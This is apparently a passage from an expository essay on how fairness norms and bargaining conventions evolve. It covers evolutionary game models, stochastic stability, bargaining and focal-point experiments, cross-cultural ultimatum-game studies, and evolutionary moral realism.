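The runs ended in equal division between 57 and 63 percent of the time, whether the money came in quarters, dimes or pennies. More than a third never reached it, even though it is the only demand that newcomers can't displace once everyone makes it. If everyone asked for less than half, a newcomer could ask for more and get it, and if everyone asked for more than half, they would all get nothing.

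### Who meets whom

Skyrms found that the mix of greedy and modest demands almost disappears if people are somewhat more likely to meet others who make the same demand. If people meet at random, the probability that someone meets a person making the same demand is *p*, the share of the population that makes it. Skyrms raised this probability to *p* + *e*(1 − *p*), where *e* measures how strongly people tend to meet others who make the same demand.

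When *e* is 0.2, greedy people meet each other more often and lose more cakes, so the mix shifts to 5/8 modest and 3/8 greedy, with everyone still averaging 1/3 of a cake. A newcomer who demands half meets someone else who demands half with a probability of about 0.2, and a modest person with a probability of 0.8 × 5/8 = 0.5. The newcomer therefore gets half a cake in about 70% of meetings, for an average of about 0.35. This is more than 1/3, so demanding half spreads.

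D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, questioned the assumption that everyone tends to meet their own kind. Meeting their own kind helps people who demand half, but modest people gain nothing from it, and greedy people do best when they avoid each other. If only the people who demand half seek each other out, the mix of modest and greedy people stays even. A newcomer who demands half then averages only 0.3, which is too low for that demand to spread.

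The unequal mix returned in D'Arms and colleagues' simulations. When greedy people could also avoid each other, its basin of attraction (the set of starting populations that evolve towards it) grew by about 67 percent. It grew by roughly another 13 percent when searching for the right partner reduced a person's payoff, since modest people don't need to search. Meetings that reflect what each person wants don't reliably favour equal division.

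Alexander and Skyrms then showed that the helpful kind of meeting can arise without being assumed. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each played the ten-dime game with eight neighbours and then copied the most successful player nearby. Equal division took over in more than 99.5 percent of runs, in about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 for the replicator dynamics. It failed only when fewer than 17 players started by demanding five dimes.

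A patch of players who demand five grows into a neighbouring region where people demand four or six. Players just inside the patch have eight neighbours who also demand five, so they each collect 8 × 5 = 40. A player on the border who demands six gets nothing from the three neighbours who demand five. Even if the other five neighbours all demand four, that player collects only 5 × 6 = 30. Players at the border therefore copy those in the patch and demand five.

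More extreme demands can briefly push the patch back. Someone who demands nine and has five neighbours who demand one collects 45, so everyone nearby copies the demand for nine. The copiers are then surrounded by others demanding nine, and the patch soon recovers the lost ground.

To find out whether neighbours or the copying rule made the difference, Alexander and Skyrms gave each player new, randomly chosen neighbours in every generation. Equal division won only 6,833 of 10,000 runs, compared with 9,972 when the neighbours stayed the same.

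Equal division is very likely when people have fixed neighbours, copy those who do well and can't choose their partners. D'Arms and colleagues had already questioned the assumption about copying, since someone who lives among modest people and thinks about it should be greedy. The neighbour model is most convincing for small, settled communities, and Alexander and Skyrms suggest that early human culture was closer to it than to random meetings between strangers.

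### Rare errors on Myerson's islands

In the models so far, a population that reaches a stable arrangement stays there. Real people sometimes experiment or make mistakes, and if enough of them do so at once, the rest may do better by switching. Some arrangements take more simultaneous errors to upset than others. In the long run, when errors are very rare, the population spends nearly all its time in the arrangements that are hardest to leave compared with how hard they are to reach. Game theorists call these arrangements stochastically stable.

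Myerson's two islands show what this can lead to. The table gives an islander's payoff.

| | Other is friendly | Other is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 50 | 0 |
| Aggressive | 40 | 20 |

Being friendly is the better choice only if more than two-thirds of the others are friendly. It takes just over a third of the islanders turning aggressive by mistake to upset the good arrangement, but just over two-thirds turning friendly by mistake to upset the bad one.

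Suppose an island has 31 people who all meet each other every round, respond to what the others did in the previous round, and each err once in 20 rounds on average. Going from friendliness to aggression takes 11 errors at once, which happens about once in six million rounds. Going back takes 21, which happens about once in 80 billion billion rounds. In the very long run, the islanders are almost always aggressive, even though they would all prefer the friendly equilibrium.

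In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, proved results of this kind for games with two players and two options each. If the two equilibria differ in risk, the process selects the risk-dominant (safer) one, even if the other is better for everybody. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes learning will find the best solution. The process selects aggression even though it is a mistake by the one standard that doesn't favour anybody's goals, which is whether another option is better for everybody.

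The result depends on islanders erring equally often in both arrangements. If they experimented much more when life was bad, 21 errors under aggression could become more likely than 11 under friendliness. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that you can make the process select any stable arrangement by choosing how error rates vary between situations. A model that relies on rare errors therefore needs evidence about what errors people make.

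It also needs enough time. If the islanders play once a day, six million rounds take over 16,000 years. In the ten-dime game, a population of 10,000 stuck with demands of four and six would escape only if 1,334 people demanding six happened to try five at the same moment. Alexander and Skyrms doubt that an explanation that requires such a long wait can account for the norms people have now.

### Why Young's two models disagree

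Everyone in the cake game is in the same position, but owners A and B want different things, one fruit and the other a wetland. We can model them with two large groups of equal size, fruit growers and wetland lovers, who meet in pairs to bargain over fields like A and B's. They know how earlier bargains went and usually make the best response to them, but sometimes make mistakes.

Young studied two versions of this process. In the 1993 version, each side names what it wants and gets it if the demands are compatible, as in the cake game. As errors become rare, the usual bargain approaches the Nash solution, which gives the orchard 1/4 of the years. If one side knows about more past bargains than the other, it gets a larger share. In *Conventional Contracts*, Young (1998) studied contracts that each side expects the other to insist on because they are customary. He found that the process tends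 to select efficient contracts near the centre of the Pareto frontier. Specifically, it selects the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives the orchard 2/5 of the years.

The crucial difference is that someone who asks for too little still gets what they asked for in the 1993 version, while in the 1998 version both sides get nothing unless they name the same terms.

People give way easily if asking for too little is safe. Suppose a few fruit growers start demanding one more percentage point of orchard years. A wetland lover who refuses risks losing the whole deal with them, while one who gives way loses only a little of the payoff. The convention therefore drifts towards whichever side would lose the larger proportion of its payoff by giving way. At an orchard share of 2/5, a wetland lover would lose 1.7 percent by conceding one point and a fruit grower 1.1 percent, so fruit growers give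 way first. At 1/4, each would lose 1.3 percent, and the drift stops.

If both sides must name the same terms to make a deal, giving way is no longer safe, because it loses the deal with everyone who hasn't changed. The easiest way to upset a convention is for people on one side to mistakenly offer the contract that is best for the other side. People are most easily tempted to switch when the convention gives them only a small fraction of the most they could get, so the convention that is hardest to upset gives both sides the same fraction, which is Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule.

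It may seem odd that conventions would collapse because people accidentally offer to take a worse deal. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, assumed instead that people who depart from custom are trying to get more, like employers who lock out workers whose demands they think are excessive. Their example has three possible contracts between two sides, here called tenants and landlords. The last two columns of the table show what fraction of one side must depart from a contract at the same time before the other side switches.

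| Contract | Tenant gets | Landlord gets | If people err in either direction | If people only ask for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60 | 12% | 75% |
| 2 | 12 | 20 | 25% | 71% |
| 3 | 36 | 1 | 2% | 75% |

When errors go in either direction, contract 2 is the hardest to displace. Under contract 1, for example, a tenant gets 5 but could get 36 under contract 3, so tenants will switch to contract 3 once 5/41 of the landlords offer it by mistake. Contract 2 is also the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because it gives each side a third of its maximum payoff.

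When people only ask for more, contracts 1 and 3 are equally hard to leave. But moving from contract 2 to contract 1 takes errors by 71 percent of the landlords, while moving from 2 to 3 takes errors by 95 percent of the tenants. The process therefore selects contract 1, which is the Nash solution because its product of payoffs, 5 × 60, is the largest. Changing only the direction of the errors leaves tenants with 5 instead of 12.

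### Errors that cost more are rarer

In *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, Hwang, Lim and colleagues kept Young's rule that both sides must name the same terms, but they also assumed that people are less likely to make an error the more they would lose by it. This gives four combinations of assumptions, and each selects a different split of the field.

| | All errors equally likely | Costly errors less likely |
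|---|---|---|
| People err in either direction | Kalai-Smorodinsky: orchard 2/5 | "Logit" solution: orchard about 1/8 |
| People only ask for more | Nash: orchard 1/4 | Egalitarian: orchard 1/7 |

The egalitarian result follows from how much people risk by departing from a convention. If people only ask for slightly more than they have, about half of one group must do so before the other group gives way, whatever the current convention is. Conventions then differ mainly in this risk. People who get little under a convention have little to lose, so conventions that leave one group poor break down first. The most durable convention is the one that leaves the poorer group as well off as possible.

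The logit solution was new, and no one would have proposed it as a principle of fairness. It can give a group less when the group's best possible payoff rises, because the chance of getting that payoff tempts its members to abandon conventions that already serve them well.

To find out how people err, Hwang and colleagues ran five sessions in Hong Kong, each with two groups of ten people who played 200 rounds. Participants knew what each contract would pay them but not what it would pay the other group, so they couldn't apply an idea of fairness they already had. They departed from the best response 1,012 times, and 844 of those departures could be read as attempts to get more. Random errors would have produced some of these, but in four of the six situations with enough data, such attempts were significantly more common than chance would explain. People also departed more often when the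 best response paid little.

Both findings favour the assumptions behind the egalitarian solution, but only one session ended at the egalitarian contract. Three ended at the Nash contract and one at the contract that both remaining rules select. These results don't refute the theory, which concerns runs far longer than 200 rounds, but they show that it may be of little use for predicting what a group will do in a single session. In three pilot sessions, where people could see both groups' payoffs, everyone quickly settled on the egalitarian contract, probably because they already held that norm.

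The egalitarian result also requires comparing one person's payoffs with another's, and in the model this comparison is based on error rates. If losing 1 unit deters a tenant exactly as much as it deters a landlord, those units count as equal. But an arbitrator can't infer from this behaviour how much each would benefit from a larger share. A poor tenant may take fewer risks than a rich landlord because a loss would hurt more, or more risks because there is little left to lose.

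### When people can see who belongs to which group

Conventions can also depend on features that have nothing to do with the bargain. Suppose everyone in the cake game is visibly blue or green, and people can demand different shares from blues than from greens. If every blue demands 2/3 from greens and every green demands 1/3 from blues, no one gains by changing their demand; a green who asks a blue for half, for example, gets nothing.

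Without colours, the unequal mix wastes a third of the cake on average. Colours eliminate this waste because everyone knows who will ask for more. Greens still get 1/3, while blues go from averaging 1/3 to getting 2/3. The colour convention is therefore a Pareto improvement on the mix, even though it is plainly discriminatory.

In 2001, Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Young simulated pairs of agents who each demanded 30, 50 or 70 percent of a pie. The agents remembered their recent encounters and usually made the demand that would do best against what they remembered. When the researchers gave the agents arbitrary coloured tags, some populations came to split the pie equally within each colour, while one colour took 70 percent in encounters with the other. The agents began with no prejudice, and neither colour was stronger or more skilled.

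Cailin O'Connor built on this work in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), arguing that categories such as gender can catch on partly because they help people coordinate when they have to do different jobs. Once people use a category this way, unequal conventions can form around it without anyone intending them. In some of the models she discusses, a small group does worse because its members meet the larger group often and quickly learn to expect aggressive demands, while members of the larger group hardly notice them.

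Naidu and colleagues found instead that small groups tend to win better contracts, because chance alone is more likely to make a large enough fraction of a small group ask for more at the same time. Whether being a minority helps or hurts thus depends on whether quick learning or simultaneous demands matter more, and a modeller has to look at the particular society to decide which.

Custom can also make an unequal division look fair. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, studied farming agreements in Illinois and argued that once terms become standard in an area, they last because they shape what people there expect and consider fair. If so, a sense of fairness can result from a convention, and both sides' belief that their contract is fair is weak evidence that they would have chosen it from an equal start.

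### Binmore's theory of fairness

The economist Ken Binmore gives fairness a larger role. He starts from the folk theorem, which allows many equilibria. He argues that fairness norms evolved to select one of the many efficient equilibria available to our prehuman ancestors, who faced this problem whenever they shared food. Binmore (2006) restates this claim in a symposium on his book *Natural Justice* (2005). In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) notes that animals that share food insure themselves against hunger. But many sharing arrangements provide this insurance, and a group that fights over which one to use loses some of the benefit.

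In Binmore's theory, people settle such questions by imagining, like Harsanyi's observer, that they don't know which party they will be. But he argues that Harsanyi's answer, maximising the average, requires someone to enforce the result. Suppose A and B agree to toss a coin for the whole field. The loser has a reason to demand another toss, and if nobody can enforce the result, the agreement won't last. Only an arrangement that leaves both equally content with their roles avoids this problem, so Binmore arrives at the egalitarian solution.

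To apply it, the owners need a rate at which to compare their gains, and Binmore thinks culture supplies one. Over a long period, people who can get more by pressing their advantage change the rate, until the "fair" division matches what plain bargaining would have given. For the field, the rate would drift to 6 of A's units for 4.5 of B's. The owners would then call 1/4 fair, though it is only the Nash solution. On this view, fairness norms help people find an equilibrium quickly when circumstances change, but they don't protect the weak for long.

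Herbert Gintis, another economist who worked on the evolution of cooperation, objected that Binmore relies too heavily on self-interest. In experiments, many people pay to punish unfairness by strangers they will never meet again. Binmore's account of fairness as a device for choosing among self-interested equilibria doesn't obviously explain this, though he can answer that people bring habits from repeated dealings into the laboratory. His history is also open to doubt, because nobody observed how our ancestors came to divide food. The habit of sharing could have come from affection within families, fear of stronger rivals or several causes at once.

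D'Arms and colleagues make a similar objection to Skyrms. A model can ignore psychological details only if those details don't affect the outcome, and in the cake game they do. They also doubt that a tendency to ask for half is the same as a concept of justice, since a person could ask for half purely because it usually works.

### What a large basin of attraction shows

When equal division wins 62 percent of runs, 62 percent of possible starting mixes lead to it. Treating that share as a probability assumes that every starting mix is equally likely. A society that began with a few strong families and many dependants may have started far from any mix that leads to equal division.

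The size of a basin shows only how likely an outcome is under those rules of learning, even when the basin covers nearly every starting point, as equal division's does on the grid. By similar reasoning, mutual aggression is likely on Myerson's islands, but nobody would call it the better equilibrium for that reason. Alexander and Skyrms call the equal split fair on the basis of two principles, not their simulations. The principles are that a division should not leave everybody worse off than they could be, and that people in the same position should get the same. They apply just as well to the populations that ended up greedy and modest.

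## What do people with conflicting interests settle on?

Models of learning require assumptions about how people copy each other and make mistakes. Experimenters can instead give people something to divide and watch what they do. Most of these experiments use students and small sums, but anthropologists have also run one of them with hunters, herders and farmers around the world.

### Obvious answers and unequal payoffs

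Schelling thought an obvious option could settle a dispute even when it favoured one side. He imagined two advancing armies that both halt at a river because each expects the other to stop there, although this leaves one army with more land.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested the idea in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). They asked people to imagine being paired with a University of Chicago student and choosing between the Sears Tower, then the city's tallest building, and the less famous AT&T Building. When meeting at either building paid both players the same, 90 percent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower. In another version, meeting paid one player $100 and the other $101, and the building determined who got the extra dollar. Only 60 percent of 99 people then chose the Sears Tower. If both players choose it at these rates, they meet 82 percent of the time in the first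 version and 52 percent in the second, barely above the 50 percent they would get by tossing coins.

The researchers found the same problem in games where players chose between X and Y. One player did slightly better if both chose X, and the other if both chose Y. The table uses figures from *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a review of this research by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020).

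| What a matching pair gets | Players who chose X | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% |

When the players' payoffs differed by only ten cents, those who would earn more from X chose it less often than their partners did. They may have given way because they expected their partners to go for the extra ten cents. When the difference was $1 or $5, most players chose the option that paid them more. In both cases, partners often chose different options. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, found that raising the stakes made people choose the obvious option more often when payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal.

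The wording of the task also matters. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (2013), Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues gave two players a board with valuable discs on it. Each player had a home square and separately claimed discs. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. On some boards one disc lay closer to each player, which suggested an obvious division, while on others the positions suggested none.

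| Value of the two discs | Share of the money earned with the hint | Share earned without it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

People seem more willing to follow a hint when dividing objects than when choosing between X and Y. But they still follow it less as the conflict grows, and the small difference in the last row could be due to chance.

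Unequal payoffs could cause this in two ways. People might dislike getting less than their partner, or might be holding out for the option they prefer. To separate these explanations, Isoni and two colleagues devised the "pizza night" game, in which a husband and wife must meet at one of two pizza places. The wife will enjoy the meal more than her husband, but by the same amount at either place, so they have no conflict over where to go. Pairs coordinated more often in this game, even when one player got 17 and the other 4, than when each player had a different favourite. Unequal payoffs therefore hinder coordination less than having to settle who gets more.

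Hiding the other player's payoffs doesn't solve the problem. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) found that players who knew only their own payoffs still let those payoffs influence their choices, even though this knowledge couldn't help them coordinate.

Cues about the players may work better. In 1993 Russell Cooper and colleagues studied a game with the same structure as the two diners' problem, in which coordinating earned one player 600 points and the other 200. Pairs reached the first player's favourite outcome only 19 percent of the time. When the first player chose earlier, but the second couldn't see the choice, this rose to 62 percent. Going first made that player the obvious one to favour, even though it gave them no power over the other. When the first player could send a message, it rose to 96 percent.

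Social categories can have a similar effect. In a Swedish experiment that Håkan Holm published in 2000, both men and women pressed harder for their favourite outcome when they knew their partner was a woman. This helped mixed pairs coordinate on the man's favourite outcome but made coordination harder for two women. A study with Americans found the effect only among women. These results fit O'Connor's account of how unequal conventions can form around gender, although the players may also have been acting on attitudes they already held.

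Some people turn down an advantage that a cue offers them. Judith Mehta and colleagues (1992) dealt each of two players four cards from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and the players had to agree how to share the money. When each had two aces, 95 percent asked for £5. When one had three aces and the other had one, a third of those with one ace asked for £2.50, but only 12 percent of those with three asked for £7.50. About half of each group asked for £5. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025) also reports that players sometimes declined an advantage, and gives evidence that people ask "what should we do?" as well as "what should I do?"

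### Bargaining with time to talk

Schelling expected arbitrary cues to matter even when people can talk. If talks have a fixed deadline, the last moment is a game without communication. Someone who expects a cue to favour them in that moment has no reason to accept a worse deal beforehand.

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, tested this with 30 versions of the disc game. For 90 seconds, each player could see the other's claims and change their own. They usually agreed on a division that wasted nothing and was as equal as possible, even when the discs' positions suggested a different one. The positions mattered mainly when two divisions were equally good by these standards and one player had to get the larger share.

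One board had discs worth £5, £1 and £5. The players could have taken £5 each and left the £1 disc unclaimed, but across the experiment they rarely left anything unclaimed. They would rather accept an unequal division than waste money to avoid one. Communication therefore seems to help people follow the Pareto criterion, which ranks a split of £6 and £5 above a split of £5 each.

Without communication, they follow it less reliably. Zoe Bett and colleagues (2016) had pairs choose between an option that paid one player 7 and the other 6, and an option that paid both 6. One player gained from the first option and the other lost nothing, but 40 percent of people in each role chose the equal option. This is the same kind of choice as the one between the wetland and the fenced reserve, where B is indifferent. Some players may have preferred equality, and others may have expected their partner to.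 When the equal option paid both players less than 6, nearly everyone rejected it.

Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, found that many pairs chose an unequal agreement with the highest total earnings over an equal one that was also efficient, meaning that neither person could earn more without the other earning less. They did so more often when the unequal agreement paid one person more, even though this increased the inequality. Many people were willing to give up some equality for a larger total, as a utilitarian arbitrator would be.

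Galeotti and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose equal payments when these were a compromise between two unequal agreements than when there was only one unequal alternative. Suppose a pair can choose £5 each or an agreement that pays one person £9 and the other £4. Adding a third agreement that reverses the unequal payments makes £5 each the middle option. The finding conflicts with Nash's contraction independence axiom, under which removing an agreement that nobody chose should make no difference. The axiom might still be a good rule for an arbitrator, but it doesn't describe how these people bargained.

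### Learning the other person's prize

Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf (1979) devised a game to test whether interpersonal comparisons affect bargaining. Two players divide 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gives its owner a 1 percent chance of winning that player's own prize. If they can't agree in time, both get nothing.

Suppose A's prize is $20 and B's is $5. Nash's rule gives each player 50 tickets. If A gets *t* tickets, B gets 100 − *t*, and each player's gain is their share of the tickets times the value they put on their prize. The product of the gains is therefore largest when *t*(100 − *t*) is largest, at *t* = 50. The size of the prizes only changes the units, which don't matter under Nash's scale invariance axiom. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule also gives an equal split, because each player could hope for at most 100 tickets. But 50 tickets are worth $10 on average to A and only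 $2.50 to B. For both to earn the same on average, A would need 20 tickets and B 80, which would be worth $4 to each.

Players commonly split the tickets equally when they knew only their own prize, but often moved towards equal earnings when they knew both prizes. Nash's rule doesn't depend on this information, so it can't explain why the agreements changed.

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested how agreements depended on which player knew both prizes. As Isoni and colleagues summarise the results, agreements stayed close to a 50–50 split of the tickets unless the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes, in which case they tended towards equal earnings. It makes sense that this player's knowledge mattered most, because they had a reason to demand more tickets and needed to know about the larger prize to make the case.

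People in these games behaved as if a dollar to one player could be compared with a dollar to the other, but this compares money rather than how much each person benefits. The experiments also don't show that equal earnings are the right solution, because the players bargained over which of two ideas of equality to use. In games of this kind, 10 to 20 percent of negotiations failed completely, apparently partly because players disagreed about which division was obvious.

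### Groups trained towards different solutions

If one bargaining solution were uniquely reasonable, we might expect groups that started elsewhere to find it. Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) tested this in *Focal Points and Bargaining* with 252 University of Michigan students in groups of 12. The students played a demand game like the one for dividing a cake, but they bargained over lottery tickets, which gave them a chance at a $10 prize after every ten games.

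The game had two roles, and the players switched between them. The person in the first role could get up to 10 tickets and the person in the second up to 5. The researchers chose the possible payoffs so that four familiar rules would give different answers.

| Solution | First role | Second role | Average over both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.8 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
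| Nash | 8.4 | 2.9 | 5.65 |
| Utilitarian | 9.9 | 2.1 | 6 |

Each group began with ten practice games against computer players that gradually moved towards one of these solutions. The students followed, so their claims were close to that solution when they began playing each other. They then played 40 real games, choosing new claims as they saw what the others did.

The groups trained on the egalitarian solution abandoned it. By the end, the typical claim in the first role was between 6.35 and 7.2 tickets, depending on the group. The groups trained on the utilitarian solution also moved away from theirs, while those trained on Nash's stayed close to it. Nearly every group finished so close to an exact equilibrium that a player could have gained only about a penny or less by changing a typical claim. The range of these equilibria included both Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, so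 the experiment couldn't show whether the latter would have been stable outside that range.

The same process of adjustment led some groups to a better arrangement and others to a worse one. Leaving the egalitarian solution helped everyone, because players spent about half their time in each role and an average of 5 tickets is better than 4.1. Groups that left the utilitarian solution would have won more over the whole session by staying there, but in any single game someone could do a little better by claiming a different amount.

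Afterwards, the researchers asked each student what division would be fair. The answers closely followed what the student's group had ended up doing. The typical "fair" claim for the first role ranged from 5.55 to 7.1 in groups that had started at the egalitarian solution, and from 7.95 to 8.2 in groups that had started at Nash's. Differences in the groups' final claims accounted for 73 percent of the variation in their typical answers. Students' own last claims accounted for only 14 percent of the variation in individual answers.

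This supports Young and Burke's suggestion that custom shapes what people consider fair. It isn't conclusive, because students who knew they would play both roles had little reason to object to a lopsided division. When the researchers asked whether people in such a game ought to "play fair" or could use their bargaining power, only 89 of the 252 chose "play fair".

The screen display may also have affected the result, because it showed students which claim would have earned them the most against the others' latest claims. Binmore and colleagues removed this information for five more groups trained on the egalitarian solution, and those groups drifted away from it in a similar way. But students could still see what everyone else had claimed. People who see less, or who care more about the outcome than about a few lottery tickets, might keep to a norm for longer.

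### Offers in fifteen small societies

In 2014, Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing reported a game in which Indians and Americans chose between two unequal outcomes and an equal one. The equal outcome was the most common choice. But Indians were more likely than Americans to choose an unequal outcome when a label drew attention to it, while Americans responded more strongly when the label drew attention to the equal outcome. An experiment with students from only one country therefore can't show what people in general consider a reasonable division.

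Customs also differ within one region. In a 1984 survey of villages in West Bengal, cited in *On the Origin of Convention*, Pranab Bardhan found that landowners and tenants shared the rice crop in ratios from 3:1 to 1:3. Two-thirds of the villages split it equally. Some of the differences may reflect who paid for seed and other costs, so an unequal split of the crop doesn't necessarily mean that one side got a better deal.

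The best-known comparison uses the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. In most experiments, proposers offer 40 to 50 percent on average, and responders often reject offers below 20 percent. An equal split is usually the most common offer.

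*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich et al., 2001) reports how people in fifteen small-scale societies played the game, usually for at least a day's wages. The average offer ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never rejected an offer, however low. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some proposers offered more than half, and responders often refused. Accepting a large gift there can oblige a person to return it whenever the giver chooses, so refusing a generous offer may be sensible.

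Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living depended more on working with people outside the family. Lamalera's hunters go out in large crews and divide each whale by detailed rules, whereas Machiguenga families work mostly on their own. This suggests players applied rules from daily life to an unfamiliar game. But with only fifteen societies, and different researchers running the game in each, it's hard to be sure what caused the differences. A low offer to an anonymous partner also doesn't show that the Machiguenga are ungenerous to people they know.

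No society played as if everyone cared only about money. Beyond that, the results give little support to the idea that people everywhere recognise one correct division. Even equal division, which students in rich countries favour, was far from standard.

### What societies praise

Surveys of moral values show much more agreement. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting what others already possess.

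The researchers searched anthropologists' accounts of ethics in 60 societies for these kinds of behaviour and recorded whether people thought each was good or bad. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly from others because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of them. Most of the seven values appeared in most of the societies, and in every region of the world.

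In *Moral Universals* (2024), Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the study to 256 societies. They made a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven values and used a computer to count how often those words appeared in accounts of a further 196 societies. Again, most of the values appeared in most societies, with small differences between regions and between ways of getting food.

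One weakness is that the researchers chose the seven categories in advance, so any rules about food, sex, worship or purity that fell outside them would not count against the theory. The surveys can therefore support the claim that people widely approve of cooperation, but not the stronger claim that morality is nothing more than cooperation. Some categories also imply approval. "Bravery" is a word of praise, and someone who disapproves of a dangerous act is more likely to call it reckless.

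The coding raises other doubts. Most of the accounts were written by outsiders, who chose what to record and described it in their own moral vocabulary. They may have recorded what people said they admired more often than what people did or argued about. A missing judgment is hard to interpret, because the anthropologist might never have asked. Counting words by computer lets researchers study many more societies, but it can miss the difference between praising obedience and complaining about it. The researchers checked the computer's results against the earlier hand coding, which is useful but can't correct any bias that both methods share.

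Even so, these problems probably don't explain the whole result. If many societies had condemned returning favours or helping relatives, anthropologists would surely have recorded it.

### Shared values and different terms

The surveys and the ultimatum games are compatible because the surveys measure whether people approve of a kind of behaviour, while the games measure how much they decide to give and to whom. A Machiguenga proposer and a Lamalera whale hunter could both believe in returning favours and helping relatives, yet disagree about what they owe an anonymous partner.

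The seven values can also conflict. Suppose owner B has used the wetland for years, A's relatives need the fruit and a village elder wants the field divided equally. Respecting possession, helping relatives, deferring to superiors and dividing a disputed resource would then lead to different plans. People who accept all seven values still have to decide which matters most, and the surveys don't show that societies rank them in the same order.

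Societies could agree for reasons other than having discovered a moral truth. Humans have similar needs, and evolution may have given them similar feelings about kin, rivals and cheats. Societies have also learned from one another, so 256 societies do not provide 256 independent pieces of evidence. And many people can agree on something terrible. For much of history, societies with very different religions and governments accepted slavery.

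A group can approve of acts that harm people outside it. Warriors who help each other and show courage while raiding a village display two of the seven values, but their victims have no reason to accept the raid. Deferring to superiors can keep the peace but also keep a cruel ruler in power. A survey that records only whether a society considers each kind of act good won't settle such cases.

Wide agreement better supports a more modest conclusion. If societies with different histories keep rewarding people who return favours and discouraging those who take what others possess, these practices probably help people live together. That would make them right relative to that goal, in the same way that Ostrom's conditions are right relative to the goal of managing shared resources.

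## Are facts about what makes cooperation work moral facts?

If returning favours helps people live together, it does so whether or not they notice. Everyone who has ever lived in a village can be wrong about what keeps its canals running. Some philosophers think that facts like these make moral claims true or false. If they are right, one arrangement could be morally better than another, and we could find out which through research like Ostrom's on fisheries and forests.

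### From useful norms to true ones

Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, hold that moral facts are facts about cooperation and about what supports or undermines it. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. People gain a lot from cooperation, but only if others choose them as partners. The most reliable way to seem trustworthy is usually to be trustworthy, so people benefit from taking norms of fair dealing to heart.
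2. As human groups became more complex, people could no longer settle each question about property, family duties or shared work as it came up. Their usual ways of acting became expectations and then norms.
3. Some norms produce larger and more lasting gains from cooperation than others. Which ones do so is an objective matter, and Ostrom's conditions are an example.
4. Moral thinking evolved, both genetically and culturally, partly to detect these differences and respond to them.
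5. A moral rule is therefore true if it belongs to a near-optimal set of norms. If people adopted such a set, it would produce large gains and distribute them well enough for cooperation to last.

"Do not be cruel" probably belongs to most such sets. Sterelny and Fraser think this helps explain why people came to accept the rule and stopped treating executions as public entertainment. They suggest that if humans could cooperate only by supporting cruel punishments, we would probably feel differently about cruelty.

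On this view, the evidence for a moral claim includes studies of shared resources, game theory and what happens to people who live by different norms. The surveys showing that people almost everywhere praise cooperation are consistent with the fourth step, but they can't establish the fifth, which says what makes a moral rule true.

The resulting truths don't depend on anyone's moral opinions, but they do depend on what people are like, because what makes cooperation worthwhile depends partly on what people want. Sterelny and Fraser also expect several sets of norms to be near-optimal, and the best ones for a group to depend on its size, diversity and way of life.

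They claim to vindicate moral thought only partly, and they compare it to ancient astronomy. People in the Roman Empire thought the sun and moon were planets and the earth was not. But they could recognise particular stars, and many of their simpler beliefs about the sky were true, so they could navigate, tell the time and follow the seasons. Beliefs about witches had no such value. Burning people didn't prevent crop failures, and changing the details of what witches supposedly did would have made no difference.

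People similarly mix moral thinking with origin myths and strange ideas about purity, and elites influence it to suit themselves. Norms also show who belongs to a group and let people predict each other's behaviour. Where custom forbids men and women to talk to each other, anyone who ignores it will seem odd and unreliable. People there therefore have a reason to believe such talk is wrong, even though the norm prevents useful cooperation.

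Copp's *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?* starts from a similar idea, that the point of morality is to enable people to get along, cope with shared difficulties and meet their needs. In his 1995 book *Morality, Normativity, and Society*, he argued that "torture is wrong" is true if a rule against torture belongs to the moral code that the society would be rational to choose. He later dropped the reference to rational choice, partly because the standard of rationality would itself need justifying. In the revised version, the right code is the one that would best enable the society to meet its needs and further its non-moral values.

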